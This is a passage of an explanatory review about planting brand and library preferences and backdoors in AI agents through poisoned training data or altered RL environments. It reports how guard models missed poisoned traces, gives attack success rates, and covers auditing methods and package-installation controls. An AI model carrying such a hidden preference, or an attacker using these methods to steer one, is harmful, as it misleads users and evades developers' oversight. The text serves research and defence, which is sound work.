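Attack success is the share of tasks in which the student leaked the information after reading the same planted text. The students sometimes followed that text before tuning, so the training accounts for a rise of 83 points on τ-Bench and 51 on WebArena. The poison may still have limited the improvement in task success, because the table compares each student with the same model before tuning, and the researchers report no student tuned on clean traces from the same pipeline. They did make that comparison when they put poisoned examples directly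 into the data, and task success was about the same with and without poison.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The student imitated the teacher's actions, and no reward reinforced its own attempts. For WebArena, judge models discarded traces that looked poor, but enough poisoned ones passed. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can get behavior into training data by changing an environment, but not that rewards would teach a model the same behavior.

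The safeguards mostly failed. Two guard models inspected the student's inputs and actions while it worked, but attacks still succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and about 85% and 93% of the time on WebArena. Four guard models also screened the training examples. AprielGuard, the best on WebArena, caught 69% of the poisoned examples there without flagging any clean ones, but it caught under 10% on τ-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 21% on τ-Bench but also flagged half of the clean examples.

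AprielGuard caught only 3% of poisoned WebArena examples when the researchers planted the leak directly, without a command to the agent. When there was a command, it had probably recognized that rather than the leak. A trace of an agent buying one brand of shoe contains neither a command nor a leak, so these guard models would have even less to detect.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that the examples left after screening would still be enough to plant the behavior. Their argument is convincing for τ-Bench, where 158 would remain and 100 were enough for 97% attack success in the direct experiments. On WebArena, fewer than 400 would remain, and the smallest number that had any effect was 225. The researchers did not retrain a student on the screened data.

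In another experiment, closer to steering users toward a source, 5% of the examples were poisoned directly. The student learned to visit an attacker's website in 69% of triggered tasks, but it completed only 5% of its tasks. Visiting an unrelated site takes the agent away from its work, but a planted preference for one of several suitable sites would not.

### Agents that learned to prefer a brand or tool

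In an older study, *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a brand preference by adding traces directly to its fine-tuning data rather than by poisoning an environment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on traces that included about 350 from WebShop, a simulated online store, and added 50 in which the agent responded to requests for sneakers by searching only for Adidas. The tuned agent then did this for all 100 sneaker requests in the test, while an agent tuned without those 50 traces never did.

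The agent still completed 94% of these purchases, compared with 84% for an agent tuned on honest traces for the same 50 requests. But its average reward, which measures how well the purchase fits the request, fell from 61.8 to 48.3, a drop that the completion rate alone would not show. Some shoppers wanted a color or size that the Adidas shoes didn't come in.

A second experiment came closer to offering the agent a choice between equal options. The agent could use any of three translation tools, and Yang and colleagues varied how many of 80 translation examples used one called Translate_v3. The poisoned agents called that tool more often and completed about as many tasks as the clean agent. This is content injection in an agent, but the agent again learned from examples.

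Poisoning with very few examples is unreliable. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) used two poisoned traces to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent in WebShop to buy one particular sneaker. Most pairs of traces failed entirely, and success depended on which two the researchers combined.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks, not language models, to play Atari games. The attacker supplies the opponent that the learner trains against but can't directly change the learner's weights, observations or rewards. In the boxing game, the opponent occasionally stands still for four steps as a trigger. If the learner then stands still for four steps too, the opponent starts losing on purpose. This raises the learner's score, so ordinary training makes the learner more likely to stand still after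 the trigger.

According to the paper's summary, poisoning 3% of the training experience activated over 90% of triggered actions and cut the learner's returns (its total scores) by 80%, but these results come from the most favorable conditions. The researchers tested 12 combinations of game, training algorithm and network with 3% poisoning, and the learner's response rate ranged from 31% to 91%. In the only combination that exceeded 90%, the average boxing score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when triggers took up 30% of play, but only to 75.1 when they took up 5%.

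The attack was not always as hidden as the paper suggests, because it could also weaken a learner that never saw a trigger after training. In one Pong setup, the average score without triggers was 18.9 for a clean learner, 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%.

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose responses that would hurt the learner. Standing still in a boxing match is a mistake, and it paid off in training only because the opponent rewarded it. Against an opponent that exploits the mistake, the learner loses points, so anyone watching the score can see that something is wrong. Preferring one of two equally good libraries is not a mistake, so the score would not reveal it.

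That difference might also make a library preference easier to plant, because the attacker would not have to make up for reward the model loses by playing badly. The game shows that an environment can teach a chosen action through normal interaction and real rewards. A comparable coding or shopping environment might have a simulated customer who is easier to satisfy after the agent picks a certain product. None of these studies tested this.

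### A library planted under a pass/fail reward

Guo and colleagues poisoned the data used to train a language model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They added about 200 prompts, roughly 2% of the training set, and did not change the verifier. The poison barely affected training performance. The behavior they planted concerned safety rather than product choice.

The closest experiment on libraries is in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025). It studied a form of GRPO training in which participants pool their attempts at the same problems and each trains its own model on the pool. The models wrote Python programs to solve math problems, and the reward depended only on whether the printed answer was correct. A malicious participant supplied 25% of the attempts. Its programs were correct, but they imported an extra library for some of the arithmetic, and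 the attacker could later add harmful code to that library.

Within 100 rounds of training, the honest participants' 1.5-billion-parameter models used the planted library in more than half of their programs, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The import could spread because GRPO rewards whole attempts.

This result differs from a steered environment in three ways. The first is that the attacker wrote some of the attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model would have to try the library by itself before a reward could reinforce it. The attack depended on the attacker's attempts. One defense stopped it by having the honest participants reject attempts containing tokens that their own model was unlikely to write.

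The attacker's programs were also reliably correct while the honest models still made many errors, so the import appeared in attempts with above-average rewards. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the effect weakens as the honest attempts improve. A model that already solves most of its tasks would gain less from copying the attacker.

Finally, task success fell during the library attack, and the honest models' rewards dropped markedly. The researchers could not establish why, but part of the explanation may be that the models sometimes imported functions the planted library didn't have, such as one for exponentiation, so their programs couldn't run. The researchers did not test whether the preference lasted through further training.

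### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model on three versions of the same coding environment. In the clean version, Beautiful Soup and lxml would work equally well. The second version would slightly favor Beautiful Soup, for instance by making lxml's installation fail occasionally, and the third would favor lxml in the same way. The tasks, number of attempts and all other settings would be identical. If the copies trained on each altered version chose the favored library more often than the copies trained on the clean one, the alteration would explain the shift much better than a general drift toward whichever library the model already chose more often.

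The researchers would then measure task success in a neutral environment with both libraries installed. Showing that success rates are equal takes more data than failing to detect a difference. At a pass rate near 90%, estimating the difference to within one percentage point takes about 7,000 attempts per version, before accounting for variation between training runs.

The choice rate should be measured on requests that the model did not see in training. Some could be new parsing tasks in a similar container, and others could be plain questions from a programmer, with no tools or files. A third set should use an environment where only the library that training disfavored is installed, to distinguish a fixed preference from a habit of using whatever is available.

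Each version needs several training runs, because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's choices by chance. Suppose the choice rate varies between clean runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With five runs per version, a difference between two versions would have to exceed about 22 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 20 runs per version, about 10 points would be enough. Asking each model more questions would not solve this, since it only measures the same few runs more precisely.

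Three results give good reason to expect the altered versions to work when the model trains on nothing else. The Atari learners picked up a planted action from ordinary rewards, and the pass/fail verifier in *Hail to the Thief* let an unnecessary import spread. OpenAI's models were rewarded for mentioning goblins in one setting and also did so in others.

The main doubt is whether the model would try the favored library often enough to learn to prefer it. An agent playing Atari has only a few moves to choose from, so it will find the right one by chance. But all eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used Beautiful Soup every time they started a web scraper. Such a model would hardly ever try lxml, so it would rarely get the chance to learn that lxml was rewarded more. Strengthening an existing preference should be easier than promoting an obscure package, unless the environment also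 suggests the package in its instructions or manual.

### Dilution among many environments

A developer trains on many environments, and one supplier's may be a tiny part of the total. But as with poisoned examples, unrelated material does little to dilute the effect. What matters is the altered share f of the tasks in which the choice between the two libraries comes up. If the altered tasks favor library A by a reward gap g and the honest ones treat both libraries equally, then the average gap is f × g. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal optimum from the installation example becomes

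> new odds of A = starting odds × exp(f × g / β)

Suppose again that A starts at 10%, that g is 0.2 and that β is 0.05.

| Altered share of the relevant tasks | A's choice rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 100% | 86% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 10.4% |

So honest tasks involving the same choice dilute the effect quickly. But if one supplier's 100 tasks are the only ones about parsing web pages, its share is 100%, even if the developer uses 10,000 tasks overall. Niche products would therefore be easier to promote this way than products that appear in many environments.

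Honest tasks can also oppose the preference. If A is slightly less reliable than B, so that the honest tasks favor B by a gap h, then A gains on average only if

> f × g > (1 − f) × h

If g is 0.2 and h is 0.02, the altered environments would have to supply more than 9% of the relevant tasks. Without a KL penalty, honest tasks that treat the libraries equally don't reverse the small shifts caused by the altered tasks, so those shifts can accumulate over a long training run.

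These formulas assume that the model uses A at the same rate in every environment. If the model can recognize the altered environment, perhaps from its file names or tools, it may learn to prefer A only there. Dilution would then barely weaken the preference in that environment, but ordinary users would never encounter that preference.

Experiments with poisoned training examples suggest that dilution could also have a threshold. In the direct poisoning tests on τ-Bench, which used about 4,000 examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced 1% attack success and 100 produced 97%. As in the AutoPoison experiments, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, so the results don't show which one mattered. The threshold may also differ between imitation and learning through rewards. The missing experiment should therefore separately vary the number of altered tasks and the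 number of honest tasks that involve the same choice.

### What later training might remove

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks seems to leave planted behavior mostly intact. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent with up to three rounds of GRPO on 200 tasks without the trigger. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success stayed at nearly 100%.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data has had mixed results in removing backdoors. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding models that uploaded a secret file whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. Boisvert and colleagues found that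 attack success stayed above 90% through clean fine-tuning. The behavior may have lasted because poison made up 25% to 50% of their training data, far more than an outsider could normally supply.

An attacker who controls the model before the developer receives it can also prepare the behavior to survive both stages. Zhan and colleagues did this and raised the rate that remained in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. An attacker who supplies only an environment doesn't have this access. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can only add a little text to the pretraining data, and reports that attack success increased with model size.

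All these behaviors needed a trigger that clean training tasks don't contain, so the model never performs them during later training and the rewards can't discourage them. A general preference for Beautiful Soup, by contrast, would show up whenever a later task involved parsing. If that task's container had only lxml and no way to install anything else, attempts with Beautiful Soup would fail and the preference would weaken. If both libraries worked, nothing in later training would consistently change the preference.

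## How can a planted preference be found, and its harm limited?

A developer can't rely on later training to remove a planted preference, so somebody has to find it in the training data or in the model's answers. Most existing checks look for a fault in a single example or answer, and a good answer that names the attacker's product has no such fault.

### Filters that miss the poison

Both parsing functions pass unit tests, and benchmarks such as MMLU don't test which product a model picks. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested three kinds of training-data filter on their poisoned replies, which advertised Gibble, and all three failed.

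A perplexity filter discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, because tampered text often reads badly. The poisoned replies had an average perplexity of 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so this filter would have discarded clean examples first. The test was unusually hard for the filter because the researchers measured perplexity with Gemma2-27B, which had also written the poisoned replies, and models usually assign high probability to their own text. Another model might show a smaller gap, but there is no obvious reason it would assign low probability to fluent advertisements.

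The second kind of filter consisted of three bias detectors, which look for insults and prejudice. A toxicity detector flagged none of the replies, poisoned or clean. A detector of hurtful language scored the poisoned replies at 0.008 and the clean ones at 0.006. The third, which measures attitudes toward groups of people, rated more of the clean replies as negative (61.4%) than of the poisoned ones (32.9%), perhaps because an accurate summary of an angry review is negative and an advertisement softens it.

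Finally, the researchers asked a judge model, Qwen2-32B, to rate each example's bias from 1 to 10 without telling it what bias to look for. It gave the advertisements low scores, similar to those it gave clean examples from five other tasks. Because the clean examples came from other tasks, the result doesn't show whether the judge could distinguish an advertisement from an honest summary of the same review. A smaller model from the judge's family had also helped refine the poisoned replies, so an unrelated judge might do better.

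Chaudhari and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that only the attacker knows the target. They propose setting rules for what an answer to each task may contain. For example, a summary of a product review could not suggest other products, and code could use only libraries on an approved list. A judge model would check each example against the rules for its task and send violations to a person. They did not test this proposal, and they expect a determined attacker could still get around it.

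The rule about reviews would probably have caught the Gibble advertisements, and the approved list would have caught "bs5". But rules like these can't stop a poison that shifts the model's choice between acceptable items. A good answer to a request for a running shoe has to name a shoe, and any sensible approved list would include both Beautiful Soup and lxml.

Counting names by supplier would help in such cases. Suppose 20 vendors each write 500 shoe recommendations, and Norvane appears in 2% of the examples from 19 of them but 30% from the other. No reviewer could object to any one of those 150 replies, but the total is suspicious. Counting is easy, but it works only if the poison repeats a name. It would miss the planted habit of suggesting meat dishes, or a preference that a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to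 Detect*, planted a preference for the soft drink Fanta this way, using training text that never mentioned it.

### Counting choices in the finished model

A choice audit looks for the preference in the model's answers. The auditor sends the model many requests that several products, libraries or sources could satisfy, records which one each answer uses, and compares the choice rates with those of a second model. The second model could be a checkpoint (a copy the developer saved earlier in training) or a model trained without the suspect data.

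Suppose the comparison model recommends Norvane in 10% of its answers about running shoes and the suspect model does so in 15%. The number of prompts that each model must answer to reveal this difference is about

> n = ( z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two choice rates, and p̄ is their average. z_α and z_β depend on the rates of false alarms and missed differences the auditor will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_α is 1.96, z_β is 0.84, and n is about 690.

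An auditor who doesn't know which product to suspect has to test many. If the auditor tests one product in each of 1,000 categories at the 5% level, about 50 will look suspicious by chance even if nothing has changed. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 1,000, which raises z_α to about 4.06 and the number of prompts to about 2,100 per model in each category.

| Change in choice rate | Prompts per model, one category | Prompts per model in each of 1,000 categories |
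|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 11,700 |
| 10% to 15% | 690 | 2,100 |
| 10% to 30% | 62 | 190 |

To detect the rise to 15%, the whole audit would need 4.2 million answers from the two models together. Two stages would reduce this to about 2 million. The auditor could first test every category at the 5% level, then retest the 50 or so flagged categories with new prompts and a stricter threshold. With a 90% chance of detection at each stage, the audit would still find about 80% of such shifts.

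These figures assume independent prompts. If an auditor asks a model 69 questions ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 690 answers carry only about as much information as 125 independent ones. All eight models in the study by Twist and colleagues imported Beautiful Soup every time for web scrapers, so repeating that question would add almost nothing. An auditor learns more by using most of the budget for new questions, with enough repeats to measure how much the answers vary.

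An auditor who has the model's weights can read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling repeatedly. *How Language Models Learn Taste* did this by giving each checkpoint a list of three brands in two orders and reading the probability that it would pick each one. Reading probabilities removes the random variation between answers to one prompt, but the auditor still needs many prompts, and a model may behave differently when it picks from a list than when it has to come up with the options itself.

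The wording of a question also affects which brand a model picks. In the same study, replacing "name" with "choose" changed the most common brand in 6 of 42 categories, and replacing it with "recommend" changed it in 16. The auditor therefore has to ask both models identical questions, phrased in several ways that real users might phrase them.

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built a set of over 2,000 such questions on ten topics, including hotels and running shoes. They defined nine kinds of user, such as people who are on a tight budget or care about the environment, and had GPT-4o write questions that each might ask. They then had GPT-4o extract the top five recommendations from every answer five times, and took a majority vote to reduce mistakes. Gemini and GPT models clearly favored American brands and places, while DeepSeek's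 choices were more balanced.

With roughly 200 questions per topic, a comparison of two models could detect a rise from 10% to 20% but would often miss a rise from 10% to 15%. GPT-4o's tendencies may also have influenced the choice of questions. This matters less for comparing two models on the same questions than for measuring how biased a single model is.

### Searching without knowing the target

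An audit that asks only about running shoes won't find a planted preference for a payment library. Even an audit of the right category can miss a preference that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Suppose a poison makes a model choose Norvane 60% of the time instead of 10%, but only in requests that mention a marathon. If 1% of the auditor's prompts mention one, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 58,000 prompts per model, whereas an auditor who knew the trigger would need fewer than 20.

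A malicious package is a different problem because a model may choose it very rarely. If the model names the package in 1 in 1,000 relevant answers, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 relevant answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But after one appearance, the auditor would have enough reason to inspect the package without statistically comparing choice rates.

*Distill to Detect* describes a way to search for a planted preference without guessing its topic. The auditor takes the base model from which the suspect model was trained and attaches a small trainable component, called a cartridge. The auditor then trains only the cartridge, until the combination roughly matches the suspect model's token probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it mostly learns the most consistent one. If that difference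 is a planted preference, the base model with the cartridge shows it more clearly than the suspect model does.

Talaei and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They told Petri, an automated auditing agent, to look for preferences without saying which ones. It identified the Fanta preference in 33% of its sessions with the suspect model and in 100% with the cartridge version. For a planted preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. The gains were smaller on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, where detection rose from 8% to 47% for Fanta and from 12% to 40% for owls. Even with the cartridge, Petri missed the preference in most Qwen sessions, and an auditor who doesn't already know the preference may not be able to tell which sessions identified it correctly.

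The method needs the base model and the suspect model's token probabilities, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't get. The researchers planted the preferences by training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had instructions to favor the target. The cartridge acts on the same part of the model as those instructions, which probably makes such a preference easier to recover. The researchers warn that the method may work less well on ordinary data poisoning, which they did not test.

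In another case, unrelated training barely changed a planted preference. After further reinforcement learning on math problems, a model with a planted owl preference still chose owls in 92% of answers about favorite animals, down from 94%. The cartridge method found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

Other auditing methods have had partial success with hidden behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't disclose when asked. An auditing agent had more trouble with models trained on demonstrations of the behavior than with those trained on invented documents. This is a problem for brand audits, because poisoned example answers are demonstrations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a restricted set of parameters on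 a small, fixed dataset can bring out hidden behavior without the trigger. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and the paper leaves comparison with other auditing techniques to future work.

### A difference is not a cause

A clear difference between two checkpoints doesn't show that anyone poisoned the training between them. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, preference training made models from three open families 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to pick the usual recommendation over the best-known brand. An auditor looking for a 5-point shift would have found a larger one in all three families, though none was known to be poisoned.

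The measurement can also suggest the wrong stage of training. In Olmo 3 7B, one of those models, the change appeared during preference training when measured by token probabilities, but during the later reinforcement learning when measured by sampled answers.

Retraining the model without the suspect data gives better evidence, provided the developer trains both versions enough times to rule out chance. If the preference disappears, the data caused it. But the vendor's writers may have liked Norvane, so proving intent would take other evidence, such as payments or messages.

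### Checking reinforcement learning environments

For each environment, the developer can record who supplied it, where the task came from, which package versions and manuals it contains, and which version of the grader scored it. If an audit then finds a suspicious preference for one library, the developer can list the environments that might have caused it. It takes little effort to keep these records while building an environment, but they are hard to reconstruct later. They can also be wrong, because a supplier may lie or may not know that a model based the task on a seller's web page. Saving a copy of the page would solve part of that problem.

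Developers can also scan the packages inside an environment for malicious code. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that finds sensitive operations, such as running commands or sending data, extracts the code that leads up to them, and has a language model judge that code. Examining only these extracts cut the cost of scanning a test set of 2,168 repositories from $86.25 to $5.19. The scanner averaged 93.1% across five programming languages, on a scale where 100% means no missed or false detections. The researchers then scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338 and found 564 malicious ones that nobody had reported.

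Such a scan costs about 0.3 cents per repository, so cost is no reason to skip it. Reviewing false alarms could cost more. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 clean packages, people would have to review 1,000 of them. The scan also has to include each package's dependencies, because the bait packages in the PromptMink campaign contained no malicious code themselves. It can't detect steering toward a harmless package.

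To find that kind of steering, a developer could tell the model to solve the same task with each library in turn and compare the rewards. If installing lxml fails in 20% of runs and everything else works, about 45 attempts with each library would usually reveal the difference. The comparison would also reveal a judge's small but consistent bonus for one library. A gap doesn't prove tampering, since the model may just write better code with Beautiful Soup, so the developer should repeat the test in a neutral container. At 90 extra attempts per environment, testing 20,000 environments would take 1.8 million attempts. Testing only a sample of each supplier's tasks would take fewer.

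Telling the model which library to use hides how the manuals and task descriptions influence its choice, so a reviewer would still have to read them. The automated guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested would be little help, since they missed most poisoned examples that contained no command.

Developers could prevent some steering by varying which libraries are installed for each task. A third of the parsing tasks could have only Beautiful Soup, a third only lxml, and the rest both, with equally good manuals. The model would then do best by checking what is available instead of always importing the same package. But someone has to build and test up to three containers for each task, and the grader has to accept solutions that use either library. The developer also has to know which libraries are equivalent, which is practical only for common choices.

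The most direct way to test a supplier's influence is leave-one-supplier-out training, in which the developer retrains the model without that supplier's environments. With 35 suppliers, this would take 180 training runs: five without each supplier and five with all of them. If only one supplier were responsible, the developer could instead remove the environments of half the remaining suspects at each step and find the supplier in about six steps, or 35 runs including the five with all suppliers. But removing half of the environments also changes the model in other ways, and five runs per version would reveal only large differences. If several suppliers favored the same library, removing one of them might change very little.

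A full search of this kind is therefore unrealistic for a frontier model. A developer could instead run it on a small model, though the result might not carry over to a large one, or run it only for one supplier that an audit has already flagged. No known study has tested any of these measures on a deliberately steered environment.

### Controlling what gets installed

A company that uses a coding model can limit the harm without knowing whether the model is poisoned, because the company controls what its machines install. Different controls stop different attacks.

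| Control | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of approved package names | Invented names, misspelled names and unapproved packages that a poison promotes | A malicious version of an approved package |
| Lockfile | An unexpected new version in an existing project, including one from dependency confusion | A malicious package that the agent newly adds |
| Public reservation of private names | Dependency confusion | Attacks that use any other name |
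| Waiting period for new releases | A malicious release that someone detects during the wait | A malicious release that stays undetected for longer |
| Human approval | A package that the reviewer recognizes as suspicious | A package with a plausible name and history |

An allowlist is the strongest of these controls against a planted package name, because the installer blocks any package that isn't on the list, however often the model writes its name. However, it delays programmers who have a good reason to use something new. The list should also specify where each package comes from. Otherwise, an installer could accept the attacker's public copy of acme-billing because the name is on the list.

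A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. It protects existing projects, but a coding agent normally updates the lockfile when it adds a dependency, so the lockfile would include the attacker's package.

### Waiting before installing

Several installers and update tools can now ignore releases newer than a set number of days. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), Renovate, which updates dependencies automatically, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because authors can withdraw an npm package within 72 hours, which could break programs that had already adopted it. Other tools added waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 explicitly for security. Renovate now recommends a three-day wait for npm packages in its "best practices" settings, as *package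 managers need to cool down* (2026) notes.

AWS examined a list of recent attacks through npm and PyPI and found that waiting one day before installing a new release would have avoided all of them. Datadog Security Labs makes the same claim about a takeover of the JavaScript package Axios. These findings probably overstate how well waiting works, because attacks that are caught quickly are easier to find and study than those that go unnoticed for months. Waiting still works if every customer does it, because security companies can scan a release without a victim's report.

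An attacker who poisons training data may be able to outlast the waiting period by publishing a harmless package before the model's release and letting it build up a history. If the malicious code comes in a later update, the wait applies to that update, but it helps only if someone detects the change before the wait ends. In the PromptMink case, the bait package was about five months old when it was added to the trading program, so a one-week wait would not have excluded the package itself.

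Waiting also delays urgent security fixes. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* accepts a delay of a day or two. It also recommends turning off installation scripts, which it says would have prevented most of the major attacks it considered. But the package's code can still run when a program imports the package.

### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

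The simplest control is to check that a package exists in the registry before installing it. This catches most names that models invent, because few of them are registered, but it misses a planted name that the attacker has registered.

The check can also approve the wrong package when there is no attack. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up `tabula`, a name that models suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package with that name, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. The check can also reject a valid name, such as `@ember/service`, which is a valid import in the JavaScript framework Ember but has no entry of its own on npm.

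Schipper also checked 34 package names that his coding agents had proposed in one month. The only one missing from the registries was his own unpublished package, which he had installed locally. An early version of his script mistook the ordinary words "both", "installation" and "binaries" in the agents' text for package names, and all three were registered. The sample is tiny, but it shows that finding a name in a registry proves little.

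Using the registry to train a model has the same weakness. Churilov describes a method that teaches models to stop inventing packages, using the registry to determine which names are real. If an attacker has already registered a name that models invent, the training data will label it as valid.

### Tested detectors for invented packages

*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names as the model writes them and prevents it from completing any name that isn't on a list of valid packages. It reduced invented names to zero on every model tested, with little delay and no loss of general coding ability. If the list covers all of PyPI, the model could still name a package an attacker has registered there, but a company's own allowlist would exclude it.

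Raj and Sahu built their detector, which also examines registered packages, into a coding agent. If the detector flagged a package, the model tried again, and if it failed a second time, a larger model took over. Of 300 requests, 186 produced acceptable code immediately, 28 did so after a retry and 14 after switching models, or 76% in total. The larger model failed on most of the requests it received, probably because both models were from the Llama family and tended to invent the same package names.

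The 76% depends on the detector's own verdicts, so it isn't an independent measure of safety. About a third of the requests were also designed to provoke mistakes. The first model never ran out of attempts on ordinary data-engineering tasks, but it ran out 73% of the time in the hardest group.

The detector is a classifier with 400 decision trees, but a rule that flagged packages lacking both a listed maintainer and a GitHub link did just as well. Such a rule can wrongly flag a new, legitimate package, and Raj and Sahu did not test it against attackers who give their packages convincing details. A planted package with a working product and a public code repository might look more trustworthy than an honest beginner's project, so a detector of invented names is a poor substitute for an allowlist.

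### How much a person can approve

Human approval can catch mistakes that automatic rules miss, but only if people have time to look. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) cites the company Bloom's finding that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. At five minutes each, reviewing 350 packages would take about 29 hours a month. Bloom sells security products, and its figures leave out each package's dependencies.

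Approval is more realistic if it applies only to packages that the company has never used. The reviewer should see the package's age, owner and dependencies, and the reason the agent chose it, since a name and version number give little information. Even publisher information can mislead. Bloom found that an npm system for verifying publishers relied on a GitHub repository's name instead of its permanent identifier, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attack until GitHub released a fix in October.

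### Brands and sources

These package controls don't help when a model makes a biased recommendation of a shoe, a hotel or a news site, because the customer installs nothing. An allowlist also doesn't correct a bias between two approved libraries. Customers can partly protect themselves by asking for several options and comparing them, but a poison can also influence which options the model lists.

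Disclosure helps when a chatbot's developer knows about the interest behind a recommendation, but a developer can't disclose a preference that an outsider planted without its knowledge. The developer could tell users about paid promotion, recommendations of its own products, and any training-data suppliers that sell products in the same market. For example, *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But a commercial interest doesn't always produce a bias. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

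Asking a model to disclose its own bias is unreliable. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest, but in another, models rarely mentioned any possible bias. A poisoned model may also have no information about who planted its preference, so even an honest answer could be wrong.

Independent auditors can at least measure the recommendations. Rienecker and colleagues intend their audit for regulators, researchers and companies, and connect it to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which treats large recommender systems as a possible risk to society. They plan to publish all their questions, which would let others repeat the audit. It would also let a developer train its model to look balanced on them, which auditors could avoid by keeping a second set of questions private.

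An auditor would need earlier checkpoints, training records and perhaps a retrained model to find out why a model favors a brand, and only the developer can provide these. Auditors without that access can ask the same questions at each release and publish any large changes in the answers, so that customers learn of a new preference before anyone has worked out its cause.
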